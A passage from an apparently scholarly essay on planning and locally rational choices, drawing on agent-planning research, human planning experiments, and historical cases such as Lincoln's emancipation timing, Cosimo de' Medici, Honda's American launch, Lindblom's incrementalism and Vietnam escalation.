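The simulated agents also had little trouble recognising their options. An agent in the Tileworld can easily identify a hole, and a firm on a landscape learns exactly what each change it considers would be worth. Marta would have had more trouble if nobody had phoned her about the choir and she had only heard a singer in a café mention that the director had hurt his wrist. She would have had to connect the injury with her wish to conduct, her free evening and the rehearsal that night to see it as an opportunity.

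Brand and Birnbaum (1990), in *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment*, explain why it is hard to program an agent to notice opportunities. Its surroundings have a huge number of features, and an opportunity usually depends on several of them together. Just 200 features can form more than 1.3 million groups of three. The agent may also have hundreds or thousands of plans it could start or resume, and it has to watch for the right conditions for all of them at once. Many opportunities soon disappear, so it can't search through every combination each time something changes.

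Noticing depends on goals as well as perception, because a feature matters only if it helps with something the agent wants. In Brand and Birnbaum's design, the agent therefore directs its attention to the features that the plans for its active goals need. It checks only some features in each cycle, weighing how much its goals depend on a feature and how out of date its information is against the effort of checking again. It keeps the old values for features it doesn't check, so it may act on outdated information.

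The designer has to choose a threshold for what is worth checking. With a high threshold, the agent reacts quickly but attends only to its most immediate concerns, while with a low one it is slower but more alert to unusual opportunities. This resembles the trade-off between commitment and replanning, but it arises before deliberation, because an override can respond only to opportunities the agent has noticed.

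Brand and Birnbaum point out that someone writing a thesis spends more time away from it than working on it, so an agent with a long project has to recognise chances to resume a plan as well as chances to begin one. They suggest breaking long plans into short fragments and storing the conditions under which the agent can carry out each one. The agent can then fit the fragments together in whatever order events allow. This works less well if the agent needs to invent a new plan, because their design relies on plans already in memory.

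*Planning in an Open World*, by Marks, Hammond and Converse, describes a way to notice some opportunities with less computation. Their program, TRUCKER, sends trucks around a simulated Chicago to collect and deliver parcels while customers keep phoning in new orders. It can save time by combining nearby stops, but if it checked every combination after every call, it would have little time left to direct the trucks.

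Instead, the program attaches each waiting order to information it is likely to use when it has a chance to deal with the order. For instance, if it stores an order with the address, it can come across the order while planning another trip to the same street. People do something similar when they leave a library book by the front door. The method works well when the designer can predict where an opportunity will arise, as with parcels that have addresses. Marta could use it to remember to ask choir directors about conducting work, but it wouldn't help her with the remark in the café.

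## Experiments on how people plan and where local choice fails

People planning a shopping trip look for stops they can combine, much as TRUCKER did with its parcels. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, gave five people a map of an imaginary town and asked them to think aloud while planning a day of errands there. Each person worked on six versions of the task, which produced 30 transcripts.

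In the transcript that the researchers analyse in detail, a college graduate has just left a health club at 11:00 and must collect his car by 5:30. He wants to see a film, which starts at 1:00, 3:00 or 5:00. He also has ten other errands, including meeting a friend for lunch, picking up medicine for his dog and buying vegetables, and can't reasonably expect to finish everything.

He first sorts the errands into those he must do and those he can skip. Then, without choosing a general route, he looks for the errand nearest the club. He notices several errands in the southeast of town and decides to head that way. The experimenter points out that he has overlooked a restaurant and a florist close by, so he divides the town into two areas and plans to do the northwest first. That would mean buying vegetables before lunch and carrying them around all day, so he goes back to his original plan.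 A short cut takes him past a newsstand, and he adds a magazine he had meant to skip. By 2:00 only the film and the vegetables remain, and he has an hour to fill. He decides that vegetables "don't really perish like ice cream" and buys them before the film. His finished plan includes every errand and wastes 25 minutes.

He often decided details first, and some of them changed his broader plan. He also decided to end the day with the film and the car before he had planned the middle. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this opportunistic planning, because at each point the planner works on whatever part of the plan looks easiest to develop. Most researchers at the time thought that people planned from the top down, which would have meant settling his general route first, then the order of the shops, then the streets.

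They explain it with a model in which many mental "specialists" share a blackboard. Each specialist reacts to one kind of decision on the blackboard by proposing another. For example, one might notice a cluster of errands and propose doing them together. An executive decides which proposal to take up next. Some decisions are about what to do in town, and others are about how to approach the problem or what to think about next.

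Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth describe the model as largely speculative. It is also hard to refute because it includes top-down planning as one possible method. In a study by Richard Byrne that they discuss, people planned dinner menus from the top down, choosing the type of meal, then the courses, then the dishes and what to serve with them. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth suggest that people plan this way when a task is simple and familiar. But they also cite a study in which an expert geneticist changed his experiments in response to what he observed far more than the people studying him had expected.

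In Little's scheme, an agent uses goals to choose strategies and strategies to choose actions. The errand planner also used possible actions to choose his strategy, and even to decide which errands counted as part of his goal. But nobody tested whether he would have made a better plan by working from the top down. He also never had to walk the route, so every opportunity he noticed was already on the map, unlike Marta's choir rehearsal.

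### How many decisions ahead

A transcript shows how someone plans, but not whether they plan far enough ahead. This is hard to measure from choices alone, because two careful planners may choose differently if one is more cautious. In *Do People Plan?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006) avoided the problem by designing choices in which all planners should make the same first move, however they feel about risk.

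In their game, a player chooses Up or Down, and then a random device moves her to one of two positions with equal probability. She chooses again, the device makes another random move, and she receives a payment. One of their games had these payments, in pounds:

| First choice | Position after the random move | Up then pays | Down then pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | A | 8 or 13 | 16 or 8 |
| Up | B | 6 or 20 | 6 or 18 |
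| Down | C | 15 or 17 | 2 or 4 |
| Down | D | 20 or 8 | 8 or 0 |

The eight payments that can follow Up average £11.88, and the eight that can follow Down average £9.25. A player who compares only these averages will start with Up. But she also makes a second choice, and she would never pick Down at C or D. If she chooses well at the second decision, starting with Up leaves her with £6, £8, £16 or £20, an average of £12.50, while starting with Down leaves her with £8, £15, £17 or £20, an average of £15. When each set is ranked from lowest to highest, every payment after Down is at least as high as the corresponding one after Up, so even a very cautious player should start with Down.

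Bone and colleagues studied planning in games with two successive choices. Fifty-five people played alone, and another 52 played in pairs, in which one person made the first choice, the other made the second, and both received the same payment. In another group, players had to commit to their second choice when they made the first. More than half the participants in every group did not appear to plan ahead. Their planning did not improve over the four games each person or pair played, except perhaps slightly in the group that had to commit.

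The first players in the pairs also mostly failed to plan for their partners. The researchers had included the pairs because they suspected that people think more readily about what others will do than about what they themselves will do. Such a difference would be relevant to Bratman's comparison between one person at different times and several people acting together.

Practice may have helped little because the result of each game was a poor guide to how well someone had chosen. In the game above, if one person wrongly starts with Up, another rightly starts with Down, and both then choose well, the first still has a 5 in 16 chance of earning more. The measure is also less exact because someone who guesses will start correctly half the time.

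This game has only one later decision, so it can't show how far ahead people look. In *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, Hey and Knoll (2006) therefore used games with three decisions and 64 possible payments. They arranged the payments so that people would prefer different routes depending on whether they looked ahead to the end, one decision ahead or not at all. Each of the 92 participants had four attempts at one game. Allowing for mistakes at each decision, Hey and Knoll estimated that 58.2% planned to the end, 41.7% did not plan at all, and almost nobody looked just one decision ahead.

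The last of these findings is the least secure. Only one of the two versions of the game could separate people who looked one decision ahead from those who planned to the end. In that version, 65 of 184 plays followed the route of a full planner, 44 the route of someone who didn't plan, and 26 the route of someone who looked one decision ahead. Hey and Knoll's model explains nearly all of those 26 as slips, about 18 made at the second decision by people who hadn't planned and about 7 made at the first by full planners. This explanation requires people to slip 29% of the time at the second decision, nearly three times as often as at either of the other decisions.

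Hey and Knoll estimate the same rates of error for planners and non-planners. At those rates, a full planner would make all three choices as intended only 57% of the time. Hey and Knoll's further conclusion that planners carry out their plans almost perfectly therefore doesn't follow from their estimates.

People who didn't plan may have had a sensible reason. The payments in Hey and Knoll's game stayed hidden until a player clicked on them, and players could take notes only on the screen. Someone unwilling to open 64 boxes for a few extra pounds may have been satisficing.

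### What practice changes

These games are small enough for a patient person to work out completely. So are most tasks that psychologists use to study planning, as *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out, but real plans often involve far too many possibilities for that. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a board game with about 10¹⁶ possible positions, which nobody can search in full. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

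The researchers couldn't observe how far ahead players looked, so they inferred it from a computer model fitted to each player's moves. The model gives a position a rough score by counting certain patterns of pieces, then searches ahead along the most promising lines and drops moves that look bad. It also misses some patterns at random, as an inattentive player might. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play found when the search ends.

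In the main learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move over the experiment. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A player who gains that much can expect to score about 63% against someone at her old level. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' rough scores didn't become more accurate.

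The researchers found similar changes among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app in their own time. These players began with less accurate scores than the people in the laboratory, and their scores did improve.

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they looked further ahead but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. Consistent with the mathematical results, looking further ahead is of limited use to someone who misses options along the way.

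The estimated depths of four to six moves are higher than the players' own reports and the results of some earlier studies, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers made it stop sooner, the estimates were lower but still rose with practice. The study is therefore better evidence that practice increases depth than of how many moves ahead people look. The model also passed several other tests. It predicted 41% of the moves in games between people that had not been used to fit it. The squares it searched also resembled those that players looked at.

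Whether chess experts succeed mainly by looking further ahead or by recognising patterns is an old question. Gobet and Waters's commentary *Searching for answers* (2023) describes the board-game study as a contribution to that debate. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two abilities are connected. They asked people to reconstruct positions from memory, and stronger players were better at recalling the patterns that matter in the game. Someone who sees those patterns clearly can judge each position faster and so has time to examine more positions. The researchers also suspect that knowledge matters more in chess and Go than in the game they studied, because many important features of chess and Go aren't obvious to a beginner.

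### How people choose subgoals

People usually choose their own subgoals, unlike Dietterich's robot, which had to use the ones its programmer gave it. Correa, Ho and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the route much worse (*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, 2023).

In their example, someone wants to walk from work to the post office, a route she rarely takes. She knows the way to a café that is roughly on the way, and the post office is easy to find from there. Suppose the direct walk takes 10 minutes, but working out the route takes as much effort as another 12 minutes of walking. Going by the café takes 12 minutes, but planning it takes only as much effort as another 4. The longer walk therefore saves her the equivalent of 6 minutes. If she made the trip every day, she would soon know the direct route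 and no longer need the café.

Correa and colleagues express this in a version of Bellman's equation in which thinking has a cost. If *L*(*s*, *z*) is the expected length of the route from *s* to a subgoal *z*, and *T*(*s*, *z*) is the expected time needed to find that route, then

$$V(s) = \max_z \bigl[-L(s,z) - T(s,z) + V(z)\bigr]$$

The agent may also choose the final goal as *z* and go straight there. A set of subgoals is good if it gives high values on average over all the trips she might have to make. The best set also depends on how she searches. If she remembers only her current route, she may check the same place more than once, which she can avoid if she remembers every place she has considered.

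The researchers compared their theory with other accounts on 11,117 small networks of places, then ran an experiment with 806 people on 30 of them. The theory fitted people's responses better than two rival accounts of how an ideal agent should divide up tasks. But the best fit came from a simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. In a line of five places, the middle one lies between four pairs of the others, its two neighbours lie between three pairs each, and the end places lie between none.

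This makes it uncertain whether people take the effort of thinking into account at all. They may just favour places they often pass through, and Correa and colleagues' theory would then explain why the habit works well. The habit is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know where she will need to go than to Marta, who already knows she wants to conduct.

### Taking what pays more now

In these studies, a choice now affects which options a person has later. A choice can also change how much every later option is worth. Suppose Marta can spend each week either playing in a hotel or working with her student ensemble. The hotel is always worth 2 more to her that week than the ensemble. But background music makes her playing careless, so the more of the last ten weeks she has spent at the hotel, the less either job is worth.

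| Hotel weeks in the last ten | Ensemble is worth | Hotel is worth | Average if she keeps to this mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The hotel is worth more this week whatever she has done so far. But if she always chooses it, she ends up with 4 a week, instead of the 10 she would get by always choosing the ensemble. Each extra week at the hotel gains her 2 immediately but reduces what she gets in each of the next ten weeks by 0.8, for a net loss of 6.

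Psychologists call this pattern melioration, and Herrnstein and colleagues studied it in experiments in 1993. It can occur without the self-torturer's cycle of preferences or a bias towards the present. Marta can fall into it even if she cares about every week equally, provided she compares only what the two jobs are worth now and overlooks how one choice affects the next ten weeks.

Sims and colleagues replied in 2013 that such choices can be rational for someone who is still learning how the environment works. The table shows why this is plausible. Marta doesn't have the table, and in many situations a choice today has no effect on what the same options will be worth next week. Let *q* be the probability she gives to the hotel doing this kind of damage. A week there then changes her expected total by

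$$2(1-q) - 6q = 2 - 8q$$

This is positive if *q* is below one quarter. If she has little reason to suspect any damage, she is right to go to the hotel.

She might find out by trying the alternative, but the first results would mislead her. After ten weeks at the hotel, her first three weeks with the ensemble would be worth 2, 2.8 and 3.6, compared with the 4 a week she was getting at the hotel. She would do better from the fourth week on, but would not make up her earlier losses until the sixth. If she gave the ensemble only two or three weeks, she would go back to the hotel with what looked like good evidence that it was the better choice.

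The reply is weaker if she has many weeks left. Suppose she has 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the hotel does damage. If it doesn't, she would lose 12 by spending six weeks with the ensemble. If it does, she would see the ensemble's value rise and could stay with it, gaining 556 over the 100 weeks. Her expected gain is about 56 and her expected loss about 11, so the trial is well worth making. But she will make it only if it occurs to her that her own choices might be lowering the value of both jobs.

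### When results arrive late

Local choices also cause trouble when their effects are delayed. Suppose a shopkeeper sells 10 lamps a week and wants to keep 40 in stock. New lamps arrive three weeks after she orders them. One week, 12 lamps break, which leaves her with 28. From then on, she orders the 10 she expects to sell plus however many she is short, or fewer than 10 if she has too many.

In the first week she orders 22 lamps. In the second and third weeks she still has only 28, so she orders 22 each time. She has then ordered replacements for the 12 broken lamps three times. A more careful shopkeeper would subtract the extra lamps already on their way, ordering 22 once and then 10 a week.

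| Week | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps in stock if she ignores earlier orders | 28 | 28 | 40 | 64 | 44 | 20 | 76 |
| Lamps in stock if she counts them | 28 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first shopkeeper's corrections make her stock swing further each time, even though each order looks reasonable given the number of lamps on the shelf. If each lamp above or below 40 costs £1 a week, she loses £264 in seventeen weeks, while the careful shopkeeper loses £36.

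In a 1989 experiment, John Sterman had people manage a stock with delayed deliveries and compared their costs with a benchmark. People did badly at this kind of task. The example shows how this could happen even to someone who attends to her stock every week and never acts rashly.

Long-term goals can involve similar delays. A musician who sends a dozen applications and hears nothing for two months may conclude that she has done too little and send a dozen more. If the replies then arrive together, she may have more auditions than she can prepare for. She would do better to count the applications still pending before sending more.

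### Faulty reasoning or a hidden structure

These failures don't all have the same explanation, because the people in them knew different things. Hey and Knoll told participants how the game worked and let them look up every payment before choosing, so someone who took the worse route could have found the better one. Her first choice was a mistake when she made it, unless she had decided that finding the better route wasn't worth the effort.

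Marta at the hotel may not be making any such mistake. If she has no reason to suspect that her weeks there lower the value of everything else, each choice is locally rational, but the overall result is still one she doesn't want. This may be the simplest way for good steps to lead to a bad result, because her preferences can be ordinary and she only has to be unaware of how her choices affect each other.

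The shopkeeper is somewhere in between. She knew about her earlier orders because she had placed them herself, but she failed to see that they mattered to the next one. One could test this explanation by showing people a running total of what they have on order. They would then order sensibly if their difficulty had been keeping track, but would still order too much if it was in using the information.

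The distinction affects what would help. A person who has the facts but doesn't look ahead needs time to think, or a rule that makes her consider her next decision. Bone and colleagues' players had to do something like this when they committed to both choices at once, and most of them still didn't appear to plan. A person who doesn't know the structure of her situation could think for a long time without discovering it. She needs to experiment or ask someone who has seen how things turn out. At 22, Marta couldn't have worked out how orchestras regard someone who has spent ten years as a rehearsal pianist, but an older conductor could probably have told her.

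### From minutes to years

Wei Ji Ma, a researcher on the board-game study, said it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life (Medical Xpress, 2023). The experiments leave out much of what makes long-term goals difficult. Participants know exactly what counts as success, choose from a short list of options, learn the result within minutes or hours, and can usually try again.

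In some ways, however, planning is easier in life than in an experiment. Marta has several weeks to consider a contract, while a board-game player may have five seconds to move. She can write things down, ask friends and read about other people's careers. She also has more reason to make the effort, because much more than a few pounds is at stake. People who don't plan in a laboratory game might plan carefully before moving to another city.

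So the percentages from these studies probably don't carry over, and we can't conclude that 42% of people choose careers without thinking ahead. The way people divide up a problem seems more likely to carry over, since Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth saw their participants move between broad decisions and details even in a task with a fixed map and a clear list. Someone whose options keep changing has more reason to revise her broad plan when a detail turns out differently than she expected.

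Learning from one's own choices is probably harder over longer periods. If each contract in the hotel example lasted a year instead of a week, Marta would be worse off for three years after changing jobs and would need six to make up the loss. Few people would continue that long when every result in the first three years was a reason to stop.

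## Historical cases of action without a full plan

Historians can follow a person's or a government's decisions for years through letters, minutes and tax records, whereas no experiment lasts as long as a career or a war. To identify someone's long-term goal and medium-term strategy, they need evidence of what that person wanted and expected before the outcome was known. This evidence is fairly good for Abraham Lincoln and poor for Cosimo de' Medici. There is a great deal of it for the presidents who took the United States into the Vietnam War, but historians disagree about what it shows.

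### Lincoln and the timing of emancipation

When Lincoln became president in March 1861, seven slave states had already declared they were leaving the Union, and four more followed after fighting began in April. His long-term goal was to restore the Union. In a post on Understanding Society, Little gives the example of trying to keep moderate Southern leaders from supporting secession, and he seems to have Lincoln in mind. Once the war had begun, Lincoln's medium-term strategy was to hold the slave states that had stayed, above all Kentucky, Missouri and Maryland.

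Kentucky mattered most. Bernstein explains in *Kentucky in the Civil War 1861-1862* that if the state had seceded, Confederate troops could have taken positions along the Ohio River, ready to invade Ohio, Indiana or Illinois.

In late August 1861, General John Frémont, the Union commander in Missouri, proclaimed that he would free the slaves of rebels there. Lincoln made him withdraw this part of the proclamation. When Orville Browning, a senator and old friend, complained, Lincoln replied on 22 September in a private letter, which Teaching American History publishes as *To Lose Kentucky is to Lose the Whole Game*. Lincoln argued that a general may take a farm for a pasture or a camp for as long as the army needs it, but that freeing slaves was a political act and would have meant a president making permanent law.

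Lincoln then turned from principle to policy. He told Browning that the Kentucky legislature would not move until he modified the proclamation, and that a whole company of volunteers had thrown down their arms at the news. If the Union lost Kentucky, he thought, it would also lose Missouri and probably Maryland, and the war would be too big to win.

This looks like a clear case of a strategy guiding a local action. However, Lincoln also told Browning not to think he had acted because of Kentucky, since he had taken the same position in a private letter to Frémont before he heard from Kentucky (the passage is in House Divided, an archive at Dickinson College). This denial matters less than it seems, because Lincoln had already warned Frémont in that letter that the proclamation might ruin the Union's prospects there.

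Other local actions that month served the same strategy. According to Air & Space Magazine's *September 1861*, Lincoln had troops arrest 30 secessionists in Maryland, including members of the state legislature. He also had some luck when Confederate forces invaded Kentucky, which drew it into the war on the Union side.

By the summer of 1862, the strategy no longer seemed enough. General George McClellan had failed to take Richmond, the Confederate capital. A historian quoted by House Divided thinks a victory there might have ended the war with slavery almost untouched. Lincoln decided to attack slavery directly. He told the painter Francis Carpenter in 1864 that by midsummer 1862 he had felt he had to change tactics or lose the game. The same historian points out that Lincoln had used similar language on 26 July 1862, which is some evidence that he wasn't remembering the decision as neater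 than it was, as people often do.

Lincoln had shown his cabinet a draft of the Emancipation Proclamation four days earlier. William Seward, the secretary of state, advised him to wait for a military success so that the proclamation would not look like an act of desperation. Lincoln put the draft away until September, and announced the policy five days after the Union army stopped a Confederate invasion at Antietam. The final proclamation of 1 January 1863 left slavery alone in the loyal border states, so he had not entirely given up the old strategy.

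While he was waiting, Lincoln answered a public attack by the newspaper editor Horace Greeley. In a passage quoted by Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, he said his "paramount object" was to save the Union, whether that meant freeing all the slaves, some of them or none. He added in *Letter in Reply to Horace Greeley on Slavery and the Union* that he would do more or less about slavery depending on which he believed would help the cause, and would adopt new views as soon as they seemed true. He also said he still personally wished all men could be free.

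Few leaders have described a fixed goal and a flexible strategy as clearly as Lincoln did in his letter to Greeley, but the letter is not a neutral record of his thinking. When Lincoln wrote it, he had already drafted the Emancipation Proclamation but had not issued it. Greeley later concluded that Lincoln had used the letter to prepare the public for a change he had already decided to make.

Historians also disagree about the goal itself. Allen Guelzo argues in a 2004 book on the proclamation that Lincoln expected from the start to leave office with some policy of emancipation in place. If so, he had two long-term goals, saving the Union and ending slavery, and was waiting for a chance to pursue emancipation. Other historians think emancipation was only a means of saving the Union, which he took up when gentler ones had failed. Both readings predict that he would overrule Frémont in 1861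 and act on emancipation in 1862. They differ about what he would have done if McClellan had taken Richmond, which nobody can know.

On either reading, his decisions were consistent. In 1861 he thought that freeing slaves would lose Kentucky and with it the war. In 1862 he thought that leaving slavery alone might lose the war, so a different step became locally rational.

### Cosimo de' Medici and robust action

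The banker Cosimo de' Medici took control of Florence in 1434 and founded a dynasty that dominated the city for three centuries. Machiavelli, writing almost a hundred years later, attributed nearly everything good and bad in the city's recent history to Cosimo's scheming. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) argues that Cosimo never set out to take over the state.

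They took most of their data from a book by the historian Dale Kent about the Medici party and its opponents, the oligarchs. They coded nine kinds of tie between families: marriage, trade, partnership, bank employment, property, patronage, personal loans, friendship, and standing surety for an exile. They classed 215 families as the political elite, and Kent's book gave marriage or economic ties for 92 of them. They also collected figures on each family's wealth, neighbourhood and social standing, which Florentines measured by how early a family had first held a seat on the city council.

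Padgett and Ansell's figures don't support the view of the Medici's contemporaries, who saw the family as champions of the "new men" (families that had only recently gained the right to hold office) against the old rich.

| | Medici party | Oligarchs | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 42 | 41 | 126 |
| Median wealth in 1427 (florins) | 20,874 | 21,053 | 9,052 |
| Median year of first council seat | 1318–19 | 1289 | 1349 |

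The other six families had members evenly split between the two parties. The parties were equally rich. The oligarchs came from somewhat older families, but only because they had hardly any new men. The Medici party also had plenty of old families.

The elite had split into groups with few ties to each other, and only the Medici party linked them. According to Padgett and Ansell, nobody designed this network. The party formed around Cosimo through marriages and business dealings, and he realised what he could do with it only later, during a war with Milan. The marriages in their data go back to 1394, when Cosimo was about five, so he can't have arranged them all as steps towards power.

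Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's style of control "robust action." He held public office only for short terms and hardly ever gave a speech. People who begged him to act usually left with a polite promise to look into the matter. The same action could make sense as banking, family duty or politics, so nobody could tell which he was pursuing. He kept his options open while his rivals committed themselves and became predictable.

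An example shows why this can help. Suppose two factions are equally likely to win an election. A banker who openly backs one gains 10 if it wins and loses 4 if it doesn't, an average gain of 3. If he lends to both without explaining himself, he gains 4 whoever wins. But this only works if both factions need his money enough to accept those terms. Padgett and Ansell likewise stress that robust action would not work for everyone. Cosimo could wait for requests because his position in the network brought them to him.

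The idea of robust action comes partly from the sociologist Eric Leifer, who found that expert chess players often choose moves that keep several lines of play open. Healy (2003), in *Robust Action*, recalls Leifer's remark that game theory is about games that nobody has to play. In a real game, the players can't work out the result beforehand, and a player whose intentions are hard to discern has an advantage.

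If Padgett and Ansell are right, Cosimo's case reverses the order of Little's three levels. His local dealings came first and put him in a strong position, and only then could he aim to run the state. Little's account can probably accommodate this, because people often discover what they want along the way. It has more trouble with their claim that Cosimo had no overall goal even afterwards. They accept that he wanted profit as a banker, prestige for his family and power as a leader, but they deny that he had a common standard for weighing these aims against each other. Without such a standard, it is often impossible to say whether an outcome was unwanted overall.

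The evidence for this further claim is weak, because a man who hides his aims leaves much the same records as a man who has none. Vespasiano da Bisticci, a bookseller who knew Cosimo, wrote that when Cosimo wanted something, he made it look as if someone else had started it. This suggests that Cosimo did pursue particular aims, at least some of the time.

The definition of the parties also has a weakness. Kent identified the oligarchs from lists of people the Medici exiled after winning, so a family that had opposed the Medici discreetly and escaped punishment could appear in the data as neutral.

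### Honda in America

Honda is a more recent case in which people disagree about whether a success was planned. In 1975, the Boston Consulting Group reported to the British government on why British manufacturers had lost so much of the motorcycle market to Japanese ones. The consultants emphasised scale, arguing that Honda had cut its costs by making huge numbers of small motorcycles for Japan, and had used this advantage to enter the United States with small machines and then move up to larger ones.

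The management scholar Richard Pascale interviewed the executives who had run Honda's American launch and published a very different story in 1984. They told him that they had arrived in Los Angeles in 1959 with little money and no strategy except to see whether they could sell something. They expected their larger motorcycles to sell best, because Americans rode large ones. But Americans rode further and faster than the Japanese, so the motorcycles leaked oil and their clutches wore out.

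Meanwhile, the staff had been running errands around the city on Honda's smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub. People noticed it, and a buyer from the Sears department stores called. The executives had avoided promoting the Super Cub because they feared it would hurt Honda's image among serious motorcyclists. With the larger machines in trouble, they had little choice but to sell it, and many of the buyers had never owned a motorcycle.

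In Pascale's account, Honda had a long-term goal of succeeding abroad but a mistaken strategy for reaching it, and its local actions led it to a better strategy. Henry Mintzberg made the story a leading example of unplanned, or emergent, strategy. He thought Honda's managers succeeded because they were there in person and willing to learn from what customers did.

Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, replied in the 1990s that its purpose was to help British managers decide what to do next. He had wanted to know why Honda's position was strong, which didn't require knowing how Honda had reached it. This seems a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't contradict Pascale's story, because a firm can reach a position with excellent economics without having planned to.

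In 1999, Andrew Mair objected that writers on strategy had selected the parts of Honda's history that suited their theories. Pascale's story does start late, since Honda was already Japan's largest motorcycle maker by 1959. It had designed the Super Cub for people who didn't think of themselves as motorcyclists and was about to build a very large factory to produce it. The executives in Los Angeles improvised when they changed products, but they could do so only because the company had deliberately developed a cheap, reliable small motorcycle.

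Pascale's evidence also consists of what successful managers remembered more than twenty years later. They were well placed to know that their first plan had failed, because they had to deal with the broken clutches, but they may have been less reliable about what head office had intended.

### Small steps as a method of government

Honda's managers improvised because their plan had failed, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom thought governments should proceed by small steps from the start. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy. The administrator could rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against the list. Lindblom calls this the root method. He prefers the branch method, in which the administrator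 starts from the existing policy and compares it with a few others that differ only slightly.

The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* contrasts the root method, in which officials usually clarify their values before they analyse any policies, with the branch method, in which they do both together. Suppose two policies would have the same effect on jobs and savings, but one would keep prices slightly lower and the other would bring slightly higher profits. An administrator using the branch method only has to decide which difference he prefers, not how much price stability matters in general.

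Lindblom thought this also made it easier for people to cooperate. A conservative and a socialist may support the same pension scheme for different reasons. Because they share no ranking of values to judge it by, he took their agreement as the test of a good policy. Small steps are also safer, because officials can predict a policy's effects from those of similar policies and reverse it quickly if they are wrong.

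Some people complain that this method makes government slow. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* mentions citizens' frustration with sluggish government, and gives Lindblom's view that the method saves time on analysis and responds to many people's goals. In a later article, Lindblom added that small changes made in quick succession can transform a policy sooner than large reforms made rarely.

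The objection that small steps lead to drift is harder to answer. If a department's budget grows by 3% a year, it doubles in about 24 years. An official who only compares next year's budget with this year's has no reason to ask whether it should have doubled. Lindblom's safeguard of reversing mistakes helps only if someone notices them, and each year's increase may look reasonable.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made this objection in 1967 and proposed a combination called mixed scanning. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other looks closely at the areas the first one picks out. In the same way, a government should occasionally review its main options without going into detail and make a fundamental decision. It can then proceed by small steps within that decision until the next review.

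Etzioni also thought that people overestimated how much governments achieved by small steps. American military spending, for example, jumped at the start of the Korean War, and later budgets mostly adjusted the new level. Small decisions far outnumber large ones, but many of them only prepare for a large decision or carry it out.

The proposal doesn't specify how often to hold a broad review. Etzioni thought this depended on how fast circumstances change and on the decision-makers' capacity, much as the simulated agents' best replanning interval depended on their world. He also admitted that the broad camera could miss a problem that is visible only in detail. But a review can catch slow drift without much detail. In the budget example, an official would only need to compare the present figure with the one from ten years ago.

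Bendor (2015) judges in *Incrementalism* that Lindblom's criticism of the root method has held up well, but that his alternative, muddling through, has almost disappeared as a complete strategy. According to Bendor, its separate parts are still thriving in many applied fields, often combined with the optimising methods that Lindblom wanted to replace.

### Escalation in Vietnam

The United States moved by small steps towards a large war in Vietnam that no president wanted. Eisenhower began by supporting the government in Saigon, and Kennedy sent thousands of military advisers. In March 1964, the official aim was an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam. Johnson ordered a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam in February 1965 and sent in ground troops that spring. Time reported in 1971 that 184,000 American troops were in the South by the end of 1965.

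The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, wrote in 1967 that each step into the Vietnam War was "reasonably regarded at the time as the last that would be necessary". He called the war a triumph of "the politics of inadvertence" and a tragedy without villains, in a passage quoted in *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979).

Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence official, suggests in *Papers on the War* (1972) that US presidents' major decisions on Vietnam between 1950 and 1968 followed a few rules. The first was not to lose South Vietnam before the next election. The second was to avoid drastic measures, such as bombing the North, sending combat troops or using nuclear weapons, unless the first rule required them. In a crisis, the president therefore took the mildest measure that would make defeat very unlikely for the next six months.

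On this account, presidents escalated to gain time. The Communists matched each American increase, as intelligence agencies had repeatedly predicted, so each escalation led to a stalemate with more troops on both sides. Kirkus Reviews quotes Ellsberg's description of a leader striding into quicksand "with his eyes open". Ellsberg thought the optimism that Schlesinger had noticed was largely a result of escalation rather than the reason for it. After each escalation, reports from the field improved and officials adopted more ambitious aims, until the next crisis.

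Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, disagreed with both of them. He argued in the New York Review of Books in December 1971 that presidents usually took the minimum step they thought necessary to avoid defeat. Their generals promised victory only if allowed to use much more force. In 1964 and 1965, the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb every target in the North within eight weeks, but Johnson released the targets gradually over four years. Gelb thought that presidents saw little prospect of winning but hoped that North Vietnam would eventually give up if the United States kept going.

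Schlesinger replied two weeks later that he agreed with much of this. But he still thought that Kennedy had expected to defeat an insurgency of about 15,000 fighters, and that Johnson could not conceive of the world's greatest power failing to do so. He also pointed out that Gelb himself had said most intelligence reports were ambiguous enough to support those who wanted to escalate. Both men conceded that they could well be wrong about what the presidents had been trying to achieve.

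Whether the steps were locally rational depends on what the presidents believed and wanted. Suppose that losing the war would cost *L*, that a further step costs *c*, and that it has a probability *p* of ending the war on acceptable terms. If the president stops now, he loses *L*. If he takes one more step and then stops, he expects to lose *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*. He should take the step if

$$pL > c$$

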